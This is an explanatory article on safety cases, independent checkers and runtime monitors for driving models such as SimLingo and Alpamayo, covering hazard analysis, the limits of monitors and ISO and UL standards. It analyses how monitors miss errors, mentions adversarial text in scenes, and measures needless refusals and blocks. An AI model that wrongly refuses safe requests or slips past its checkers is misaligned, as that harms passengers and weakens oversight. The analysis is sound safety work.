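| Interpret the camera image | At an intersection |
| Reach the destination | Changing lanes |
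| Comment on the driving | Making a U-turn |
| Match actions to language | Overtaking |
| Reject dangerous instructions | Speeding up |
| | Keeping a constant speed |
| | Slowing down |
| | Stopping |
| | Reversing |

For each of the 45 combinations, the analyst asks what would happen if the function failed in that situation. For example, if SimLingo fails to reject a dangerous instruction while overtaking, the car could collide head-on with another vehicle. The analyst rates the severity, likelihood and controllability of each hazard, and sets safety goals for the most serious ones.

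Yu and colleagues also include "safe events", which an ordinary hazard analysis would leave out. In these events, following the instruction is the right response, and they record what should then happen. These events matter because a car that refuses every instruction would pass any test that contained only dangerous ones.

RAISE then provides two argument patterns, templates that engineers fill in for their own system. Engineers use one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts adequate ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, because an instruction that is safe on one road can be deadly on another.

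Yu and colleagues write the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), which draws a safety case as a tree. Odu, Belle and Wang explain its main elements in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context elements state the conditions under which a claim applies. Engineers can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show where support is missing.

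### "Overtake now" with a car coming

The following illustrative branch runs from Yu and colleagues' top goal down to the evidence a developer would need for one instruction.

- **Goal:** SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
- **Context:** It drives in CARLA with one front camera.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately about dangerous and safe instructions.
- **Goal:** SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.
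- **Strategy:** Argue over each driving situation.
- **Goal:** SimLingo rejects "overtake now" when an oncoming vehicle leaves too little room.
  - **Goal:** It detects the oncoming vehicle early enough. **Solution:** detection rates by distance, speed, light and weather.
  - **Goal:** It recognises that the gap is too short. **Solution:** its decisions for gaps just above and just below the safe length.
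  - **Goal:** Its trajectory stays in the lane. **Solution:** closed-loop runs that check the car's path as well as its words.
  - **Goal:** It keeps driving safely after the refusal. **Solution:** the same runs, continued until the oncoming vehicle has passed.

The early-detection goal is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose overtaking a truck takes eight seconds, and the car and the oncoming vehicle each travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). Together they cover 320 metres in that time, so the camera has to show the oncoming vehicle from at least that far away. You and colleagues give SimLingo's image as 1,024 pixels wide with a 110-degree view. In such an image, a car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of d metres covers

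1.8 × 512 / (d × tan 55°) pixels

At 320 metres, a car is about two pixels in size. Renz and colleagues show SimLingo correctly answering two questions about objects that small, but two examples can't establish how often it would miss a car.

The training labels have a similar problem. The software labels an instruction as safe or unsafe by checking for collisions over the next ten time steps, which is only about 2.5 seconds at the dataset's four frames per second. If an overtake would end in a collision with an oncoming car that is now 300 metres away, the check would miss it. A rule against entering the oncoming lane might still mark the instruction as unsafe, but the model would then learn to refuse because of the lane, not the distance to the oncoming car.

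### A list of nine situations

All nine situations in the hazard analysis are things the car does, so the list doesn't include fog, a flooded road or a police officer. An analyst could add these, but covering six kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting and ten kinds of other road user would turn the 45 combinations into 10,800. The list would still leave out any situation nobody had thought of.

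The overtaking branch has a gap of this sort. A passenger might say "go around that bus" about a school bus that is loading children when there is no oncoming traffic. The branch then contains no reason to refuse, and the pattern for adequate instructions might even support obeying.

The list also includes situations that SimLingo can't handle. Renz and colleagues report that it couldn't follow "Do a U-Turn" because its training data contained no U-turns, and none of the Action Dreaming instructions involves reversing. SimLingo might therefore appear to reject an instruction to make a dangerous U-turn when it actually can't make any U-turn.

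Instructions, like roads, vary widely. "Get past him" could be a request to overtake or a complaint, and two passengers may want different things. Text in the scene can also act as an instruction to a model that reads images. Yu and colleagues plan to extend RAISE to ambiguous and adversarial language.

### Test results and design descriptions

Published results on SimLingo support some of the claims in its safety case much better than others.

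| Claim | Published evidence | Value for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| It drives safely | 67.3% of routes without an infraction | A direct test that counts against the claim |
| It follows safe instructions | 73.0% in Action Dreaming, 7.8% in Language2Drive | One test was open-loop with refusal switched off, and the other was closed-loop with strict criteria |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | Training on labelled examples, and none of six unsafe requests handled safely | A design description and a small test that counts against the claim |
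| It sees oncoming traffic in time | Two correct answers about distant objects | A demonstration without an error rate |

The hazard analysis lists "able to reject dangerous instructions" as a function of SimLingo, which means its designers intended it. Training the model to refuse makes refusal more likely, but only a test can show how often it refuses. Even without instructions, SimLingo committed an infraction or failed to finish on about 72 of the 220 routes. This is enough to reject the top claim for now, regardless of how strong the rest of the argument is.

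An older method, AMLAS, calls for more evidence about how developers built a machine-learned component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has its own argument pattern. At the data stage, SimLingo's developers would have to justify the 2.5-second collision check before relying on any model trained with its labels.

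AMLAS works best when applied during development. Odu and colleagues applied it from outside the project to the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts where other road users will go, and used only the stages for scope, requirements and deployment. The resulting safety case can show which requirements matter, but it provides much less evidence that the model meets them.

### From CARLA to roads

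Yu and colleagues give the CARLA simulator as a context for their top goal, so the claim strictly applies only to the simulator. Another context is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Random behaviour is a poor substitute for that of real oncoming drivers, who may brake, flash their lights or speed up in response to what the car does.

Tests by You et al. in scenes rebuilt from real drives give some idea of how well SimLingo's abilities carry over from the CARLA simulator to realistic images. SimLingo avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 41 of 60 runs, while Alpamayo 1.5, which learned from real driving, did so in all 60. SimLingo learned from CARLA's graphics, so unfamiliar images may account for much of the difference. But Alpamayo didn't complete both requests in any of the 30 pairs of runs, and SimLingo did so in only one. Good driving on realistic images is therefore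 weak evidence that a model can follow instructions on them.

*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) tests four other driving models on recorded drives that contain 135 passenger instructions. It compares the models' path error with and without the instruction at 5,012 moments, and calculates its margins of error from the number of instructions rather than the number of moments. This comparison is a good test of whether a model uses real instructions. But the test is open-loop, so it can't show what happens after the car wrongly pulls out to overtake.

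### Obeying too often and refusing too often

Any system that can refuse instructions may wrongly refuse a safe one or wrongly obey a dangerous one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose passengers say "overtake now" 10,000 times, and obeying would be dangerous 100 of those times. The table gives invented results for three settings of the same model. The last two columns show the total harm, counting each wrongful refusal as 1 and each wrongful obedience as 100 or 1,000.

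| Setting | Dangerous requests obeyed | Safe requests refused | Harm if obedience counts 100 | Harm if obedience counts 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 99 | 2,099 | 20,099 |
| Medium | 5 | 495 | 995 | 5,495 |
| Strict | 1 | 1,980 | 2,080 | 2,980 |

The medium setting is best if wrongly obeying an instruction is 100 times as bad as needlessly refusing one, and the strict setting is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. The higher figure seems more accurate for overtaking into oncoming traffic, since a needless refusal only delays the car a little. But under the strict setting, about 95% of refusals are mistakes. Passengers may stop taking refusals seriously, which is a problem in a car whose driver can override the system.

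The balance is different for "stop, there's a child behind the car". Refusing that instruction could kill someone, while obeying it needlessly usually delays the car by a few seconds. A single setting for all instructions would therefore be a mistake. This is easy to miss with RAISE, because it doesn't rate the risk of its safe events. An analyst should also ask how bad it would be if the car refused each of them.

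Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, measured both kinds of mistake for a system called Jev-AD. A fast decision model first judges the words of the command. It refuses the command if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.8, holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise passes it on. In a test with 138 commands, it blocked all 23 unsafe ones and none of the 105 safe ones. But the test was small, so the true rates could still be as high as about one in eight for missed unsafe commands and 3% for blocked safe ones.

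A filter on words would let "overtake now" through, because the words themselves are not harmful. Jev-AD therefore uses another model to predict what nearby vehicles will do over the next two seconds for each action the car could take. In one replayed scene, a passenger asked to move left while a car was approaching in that lane, and Jev-AD waited 1.5 seconds before changing lanes. Delaying an instruction until it is safe can avoid both obeying it too soon and refusing it unnecessarily.

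In replayed freeway traffic, the predictions missed about 7% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. The collision rate still fell from 48.2% to 2.8%. But Jev-AD received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, and a two-second forecast is too short for overtaking against oncoming traffic.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its support. SimLingo handled none of the six unsafe requests safely, which rebuts the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions. The 2.5-second collision check undercuts the same claim because it means the model's training gives less reason to expect correct refusals, though the model might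 still refuse correctly.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers an argument sound only after a comprehensive search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. It recommends documenting this search as part of the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. It also warns of confirmation bias, since the people who build a safety case are trying to support the system. A reviewer assigned to find defeaters would probably notice quickly that the 73.0% score comes from a test with refusal switched off.

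*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which can help reviewers search for them more systematically. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater and managing it as the system changes.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This is a useful rule, but developers could abuse the second option. They could reasonably accept a small uncertainty about detection in light rain, but not a test result in which the car handled none of the unsafe requests safely.

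### Changing the case after an incident

Suppose a test car obeys "overtake now" just before the top of a hill, and an oncoming cyclist has to swerve off the road. The developer should record the incident as a defeater, mark the overtaking claim as unsupported and disable spoken overtaking requests until the claim has support again. The developer should then find every other claim that relies on the same evidence. If the detection tests used only flat roads, for example, the claims about intersections and lane changes may need new tests too.

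A narrow repair would add hilltops to the list of situations. Waymo's repeated recalls for school buses and construction zones showed that similar failures can follow a repair aimed at the original events. A better repair would change the claim to say that the car overtakes only when the camera shows enough clear road. The car would then have to refuse on hilltops, on bends, in fog and wherever else something blocks the view, including in situations nobody has listed. The developer would still have to show that the model can judge how much clear road it sees.

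Retraining SimLingo to improve its refusals could also affect its steering, because it uses one network to interpret the scene, write comments, follow instructions and drive. After retraining, the developer would need to repeat the tests for all these functions and check that the car still accepts safe requests to overtake.

Odu and colleagues call this step change impact analysis. They couldn't complete it for Apollo because they lacked the necessary driving and simulation data, so their safety case stayed static. Outsiders can write a useful safety case for published software, but they can't keep it current without the developer's data. This matters to companies as well as researchers because the safety standard UL 4600 centres on a safety case and some laws on automated driving require one.

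The developer could also add a rule, outside the model, that keeps the car out of the oncoming lane unless other sensors confirm the lane is clear. Evidence for that rule would remain valid when the model changes, as long as the rule and its sensors stay the same.

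## Waymo's independent checker: limiting what a model's error can do

A rule outside the model can protect people even when the model is wrong. Waymo applies this idea to its whole driving system. Its cars have what Thirumalai's August 2026 post calls an "independent onboard validation layer", which checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The layer blocks any trajectory that would break a limit or risk a collision.

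The layer is itself partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. Some learning may be hard to avoid if the layer has to check whether a path obeys traffic law, because a formula for measuring gaps can't detect whether a bus is loading children. But a learned layer can make the kind of mistake it is meant to catch. The post gives no figures for how often the layer blocks a path or how many bad paths it misses, and it doesn't explain what the car does after a block.

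In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios notes that this view serves Waymo's commercial interests, because newer rivals are betting on such systems. But the case for a separate checker doesn't depend on Waymo's word, because the design is much older and researchers have analysed it in detail.

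### Propose, check and fall back

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, called the Simplex architecture, for control systems. A complex component proposes an action, and a simpler, verifiable one checks it. If the action fails the check, a fallback takes over and brings the system to a safe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what a learned controller may do rather than verifying the controller.

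Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that such a car always takes a safe action if three assumptions hold:

- The checker never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state with a safe fallback, and the fallback always leads to another such state.
- The checker is working under the conditions for which its designers verified it.

The proof is short because every action the car takes either has passed the check or is the fallback. The hard part is ensuring that the proof's assumptions hold on a real road.

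An earlier version, Perception Simplex, shows what a verifiable check can look like. It detects obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a 0.7-metre obstacle up to 50 metres away, but a person lying in the road, about 0.3 metres high, only up to 10 metres away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres only if it is driving below about 26 kilometres per hour. Above that speed it may well stop in time, but the proof no longer covers it.

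Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. In Bansal and colleagues' newer design, the checker first tells the driving model which limit its path broke and requests another path. The car takes the checker's own safe action only if the second path also fails the check.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for language models in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a text description of a simulated three-lane highway and let it choose a lane. A conventional planner then looked for a path in that lane that kept clear of other cars' predicted positions. If it found none, GPT-4 had to choose again. If no choice worked, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

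The car had no collisions in five episodes, which included more than 300 decisions by GPT-4, while an earlier system collided in four of its five. This is encouraging, but a system that crashes in 45% of episodes would still complete five without a crash about one time in 20. The average delay of 1.7 seconds was also too long for real driving. The most useful feature of the design may be that GPT-4 could only select one of three lanes. A hallucination could therefore produce only a request for the wrong lane, which the planner then checked.

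NVIDIA's Halos, which also includes software that runs in the car, takes a more conservative approach than Waymo does. NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning, that can work alongside a model such as Alpamayo. These functions are easier to analyse than a learned checker because the same input always produces the same output. NVIDIA also uses a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer apart, so that a failure elsewhere can't reach the vehicle controls. The underlying operating system meets ASIL D, the strictest integrity level for car electronics, but that rating covers faults in the system, not whether its rules are right. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on Alpamayo "independent" but, like Waymo's post, gives no miss rate for them.

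### A safe following distance in metres

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules precise enough for a checker to calculate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gives mathematical form to five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as proving mathematically that following the rules prevents collisions.

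The guarantee depends on other drivers behaving within reasonable limits. A car surrounded by highway traffic can't prevent another car from swerving into it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car
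- v_f, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least braking the rear car then applies
- B, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car decelerates at B, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then decelerates at only b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

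Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of driving. A checker can do this calculation for every point on a proposed trajectory and reject the path if the gap becomes too small.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 kilometres per hour. If an engineer assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the gap would grow to 65 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into it, and the rear car would have to slow down each time to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values, since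 these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

The formula also needs the position and speed of the front car, so the software can't calculate the gap if it hasn't detected that car.

### Errors that both components share

Suppose a driving model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker misses one error in 1,000. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the model's errors, the rate at which errors get through is

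1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of the model's errors come from a misperception that the checker shares, such as a pedestrian whom neither detects. The checker misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

1/10,000 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 1/196,000

About one decision in 200,000 now leads to an error that gets through, roughly 50 times the previous rate. If each car made one such decision per mile, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week would have about 20 of these errors a week, instead of one every two and a half weeks.

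Improving the checker's rules hardly lowers the overall rate. If the checker missed only one in 10,000 of the unshared errors, the overall rate would still be about one in 200,000. Halving the shared errors would nearly halve that rate. A developer therefore gains more from giving the checker a different sensor or detection method than from refining how it uses the same information.

It isn't clear how much Waymo's two systems share. In its December 2025 account, Waymo describes a single component, the World Decoder, that generates trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, a mistake earlier in the driving model could affect both the trajectory and the check on it. A validation layer that also measured obstacles directly with lidar would be much less exposed to this problem.

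Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using information nobody can verify, including a neural network's output. They propose a limited exception, under stated conditions, and apply it to lane positions. Lane detection and obstacle detection can be separate tasks, so a fault in one needn't cause a fault in the other. The compromise is reasonable if the two networks are separate, but it is harder to justify in a system like Waymo's, where one large model does much of the processing.

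Testing can also hide shared errors. The checker will miss about one in 1,000 deliberately bad paths if engineers test it in scenes that it perceives correctly, but about 51 in 1,000 errors that the model made by itself. Only the second test measures how well the checker protects the car. It is also harder to run, because an error that both components miss doesn't appear in the log as a block. Engineers may learn of it only from a crash, a complaint or a person reviewing the drive.

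### A clear path can still be the wrong one

Suppose an officer holds up a palm at an empty intersection while the light is green. The nearest car is 60 metres away, the lane is clear and the proposed path stays inside it. A check of distances, speeds and road edges will approve the path because none of its formulas include the officer's signal. The same check could approve a path between widely spaced cones into a closed lane, or past a loading school bus.

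*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that RSS and related methods work on physical quantities, so they aren't designed to detect that a driving model has misunderstood a direction or invented part of the scene. The researchers tested a separate monitor for one such error, a conflict over direction as the car approaches a junction. The monitor is useful, but a developer who needs a new one for each kind of misunderstanding again faces the long tail of rare errors.

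*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a broader test. A command must keep the car within

A = S_p ∩ S_m

where S_p is the set of physically safe states and S_m the set of states that fit the car's mission. The monitor also predicts where the command will lead, and rejects it if the car would later leave A. In tests with random faults, this led to more completed missions than physical safety checks alone. An engineer could exclude closed roads from S_m, but the car would still have to find out that a road had closed.

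Waymo's layer checks traffic law as well as geometry. Waymo described the layer in December 2025, but in the following year its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes, passed a loading school bus and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The layer may not have checked for these situations, or it may have misjudged them too. In the school bus case, it may have accepted the remote agent's wrong answer.

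A vision-language model (VLM) could supply some of the context that distance formulas leave out. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire beside a lane that is physically clear, and the VLM can signal that the Waymo car should turn around or take another route.

A developer could limit the harm from the VLM's mistakes by letting it add reasons to stop but never remove them. If the VLM reported an officer who wasn't there, the car would stop needlessly. If it missed a real officer, the car would be no worse off than without the VLM. But the car could never follow an officer who waves it through a red light. That would require letting the VLM's reading of the scene override a rule, which calls for much stronger evidence that the reading is right.

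### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes and mismatched reasons

Other monitors check for signs that the driving model's output is unreliable. They are attractive for driving, where not every situation can be anticipated, because they don't need a rule for each one.

One method detects unfamiliar images. Engineers train a small network to compress pictures of ordinary driving and then rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm. Another method compares a driving model's written explanation with the path it plans. If Alpamayo writes that it will keep its lane but plans a path into the kerb, the mismatch raises an alarm.

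In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared these methods on 100 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, nine of which people had judged unsafe. They also used 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. For the explanation monitor, a language model or a similar model acted as judge and received the path's position relative to the lane. The table shows the judges with the fewest and the most false alarms.

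| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Unsafe plans flagged in unusual scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images, simpler network | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar images, second network | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Explanation against path, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Explanation against path, Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 | 38 | 10 |

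The monitors for unfamiliar images did badly even in the unusual scenes, where they should have been most useful. An image can look unfamiliar because of something harmless, such as an unusual mural that fills half the picture. A plan can also be dangerous on a street that looks normal, for example if it ignores an officer's raised palm, which may change only a few pixels.

Comparing explanations with paths worked better, but the test included only nine unsafe plans. The comparison caught seven, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. Before the test, Yu, Feng and Elbaum had also rejected 50 of the original 150 explanations as unreliable, mostly because the scene didn't support them. A moving car has no person to do that screening, and if the model wrongly describes the road as clear and plans a path to match, the comparison will find no conflict.

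The tests of Alpamayo in fog and noise showed that a changed explanation can also warn of a large shift in the path, but this warning is least reliable when the images are worst. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that with the weakest noise, it caught 79% of large shifts and raised a false alarm in 4% of other cases. With the strongest noise, it caught 63% and raised a false alarm in 27%.

A VLM can also judge the path directly. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew SimLingo's planned paths onto camera images from CARLA and asked two general VLMs whether each path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Qwen3-VL flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths, and Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1%.

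The researchers then used a form of conformal prediction with separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths, so that results on the many safe examples wouldn't mask failures on the unsafe ones. They also gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the new one. With a target of 90%, the detection rates rose to 89.6% and 88.4%. But the monitors also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths, up from 0.3% and 1.9%. Calibration made the VLMs much more cautious, but it didn't make them good at telling safe paths from unsafe ones.

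The test scenes were new to the monitors, but they came from the same three families as the calibration scenes: hard braking, walls and pedestrians on the road. The results are therefore good evidence about new examples of known dangers, but much weaker evidence about unknown kinds of danger.

### The cost of needless stops

About one path in six was unsafe in the tests by Marques and colleagues, but unsafe paths should be far rarer on a real road. If one in 10,000 were unsafe, the calibrated Qwen monitor would raise about 5,800 false alarms for every correct one, and a car that stopped at each alarm would make very little progress.

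Even a very low rate of false blocks produces many of them across a fleet. If a car plans ten times a second and its checker wrongly blocks one path in a million, the checker will block a good path about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is more than 1,000 needless blocks a day.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after the checker blocks an action. A sudden stop on a freeway can cause a rear-end crash, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their emergency braking ignores the car behind. A stopped robotaxi can also obstruct an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco, but the checker counts the car as safe because nothing is about to hit it.

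An invented example shows how needless stops can cancel a checker's benefit. In 10 million decisions, the model above makes 1,000 dangerous errors, and the checker with shared misperceptions blocks about 949 of them. If one in ten of those blocked errors would have led to a crash, the checker prevents about 95 crashes. Suppose it also blocks 1% of the good decisions, causing about 100,000 needless stops, and that one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a crash. The checker then causes about 100 crashes, slightly more than it prevents. If it blocked only one good decision in 10,000, it would cause about one crash.

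A developer would therefore need to report needless blocks as well as missed errors, and count the crashes that follow a block. The monitors tested here that caught most of the unsafe paths also flagged 20% to 52% of the safe ones, so none of them should be able to stop a car by itself.

Such a monitor can still be useful if its alarm triggers a milder response, such as a longer following distance, a slightly lower speed or a request for another path. Marques and colleagues suggest something similar for the 34% to 38% of frames in which their monitor couldn't rule out either answer. Slowing from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour shortens the braking distance by 36%, and a false alarm delays the passenger by a few seconds.

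## Safety standards: one language-model function taken through the ISO and UL documents

A checker that measures only distances will let a car drive past an officer's raised palm, so another component has to interpret the gesture. Suppose a carmaker uses a VLM for this in a Level 4 robotaxi. The VLM takes a few seconds of video and outputs "stop", "go", "not for us" or "unsure". The planner keeps the car waiting after "stop" or "unsure", and after "go" it may send the car across even if the light is red. The carmaker bought the model from an AI developer and can't see its training data.

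Five documents apply to this function. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers components built with AI. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover the whole automated car.

### ISO 26262: faults in electronics and software

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the earliest date for the next edition. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a working draft of the part that contains the hazard analysis.

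In that analysis, an engineer gives each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the chance that a car is in the situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings below are illustrative.

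| Hazardous event | Ratings | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi enters cross traffic against an officer's stop signal | S3, E2, C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| A Level 2 car does the same with an attentive driver | S3, E2, C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| The robotaxi stays put when waved on, and another car bumps it | S1, E2, C1 | 4 | QM |

The level is lower because the situation is rare. Exposure is rated per vehicle, so the size of the fleet doesn't change the rating. But if a robotaxi meets an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, has about 780 such encounters in that time.

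ASIL B requires careful development and fault detection. A memory error might turn "stop" into "go", or a frozen program might keep sending an old "go". Engineers can catch the first fault with error-correcting memory, for example, and the second with a time stamp on every message.

Suppose the camera works, the chip computes every number correctly, and the VLM outputs "go" because the officer is beckoning a bus in the next lane. Nothing has failed, so a new chip or a second copy of the model would give the same answer. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet an ASIL B requirement with two ASIL A components only if they are sufficiently independent, so two copies of one model don't qualify.

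The wrong reading therefore falls outside ISO 26262. The Chinese version of UL's post, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), explains that the standard covers malfunctions, not situational awareness or the intended function. UL also expects the third edition to include more guidance on machine learning and training data, so the standard's scope may change.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends first deciding which parts of a function stay under ISO 26262. In this section's example, the camera, the computer, the message link and the planner's conventional code would stay under that standard, while the VLM would also need the methods of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

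### ISO 21448: harm when nothing is broken

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises its steps. Engineers describe the function, identify hazards and set a criterion for acceptable risk. They then look for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, improve the design, test known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring after release.

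ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. A hazard drops out of the analysis only if people can generally control it or it causes no harm. The robotaxi's failure to move when waved on therefore stays in the analysis, although its rating under ISO 26262 was QM.

A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For the gesture reader, likely ones include low sun behind the officer, a dark glove against a dark coat, and a gesture meant for another lane. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* that gestures mean different things in different countries. They also warn that a model may learn nothing about gestures from scenes in which the officer and a green light both signal go.

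ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Gesture example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known and safe | An officer in daylight faces the car with a raised palm | Confirm with tests |
| 2. Known and unsafe | Low sun hides the officer's hand | Improve the system or restrict where it drives |
| 3. Unknown and unsafe | None, because naming one would move it to area 2 | Search, and argue that few remain |
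| 4. Unknown and safe | None, for the same reason | Turn into known scenarios where possible |

### How well VLMs read gestures

Bossen and colleagues tested three small open vision-language models on short videos of an actor making traffic gestures. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong answers and has a maximum of 1. The human expert baseline was only 0.70, so some gestures were hard even for people to classify. The actor stood indoors in front of a white wall, which is unrealistic and makes the test easier in some ways. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) draws on the same datasets. It concludes that vision alone isn't reliable enough yet and suggests adding sound, such as an officer's whistle.

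A model can also identify a gesture correctly but choose the wrong response to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight settings, including a road with moving traffic. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common response for each setting, without looking at the picture, would have scored 58.3%. None of the models scored above 56.2% when given the name of the gesture in words.

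The study used still photographs and older models, and none of the people were police officers. A small group decided the correct answers, making only 48 judgements, one for each combination of gesture and setting. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a current VLM would misread an officer. But it is a good reason to score the gesture reader on the action it recommends, since a test of gesture names alone would have made GPT-4o look almost perfect.

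### Setting a validation target

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is acceptable, and a validation target states what a test must show to support it. ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking. The system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end crashes, and engineers estimate the average distance between those crashes as

B = M / A

where M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end crashes. Engineers can add a safety factor.

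For the gesture reader, M would have to be a count of encounters with officers, which ordinary traffic statistics don't record. Suppose a special survey found that human drivers dangerously disobey an officer once in 50,000 encounters. With a safety factor of two, the criterion is one in 100,000. The formula for clean records then gives a validation target of 300,000 encounters without a dangerous mistake. At one encounter per 5,000 miles, that means 1.5 billion miles, or more than seven years of driving by Waymo's fleet.

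Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce such distances. Every method had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing.

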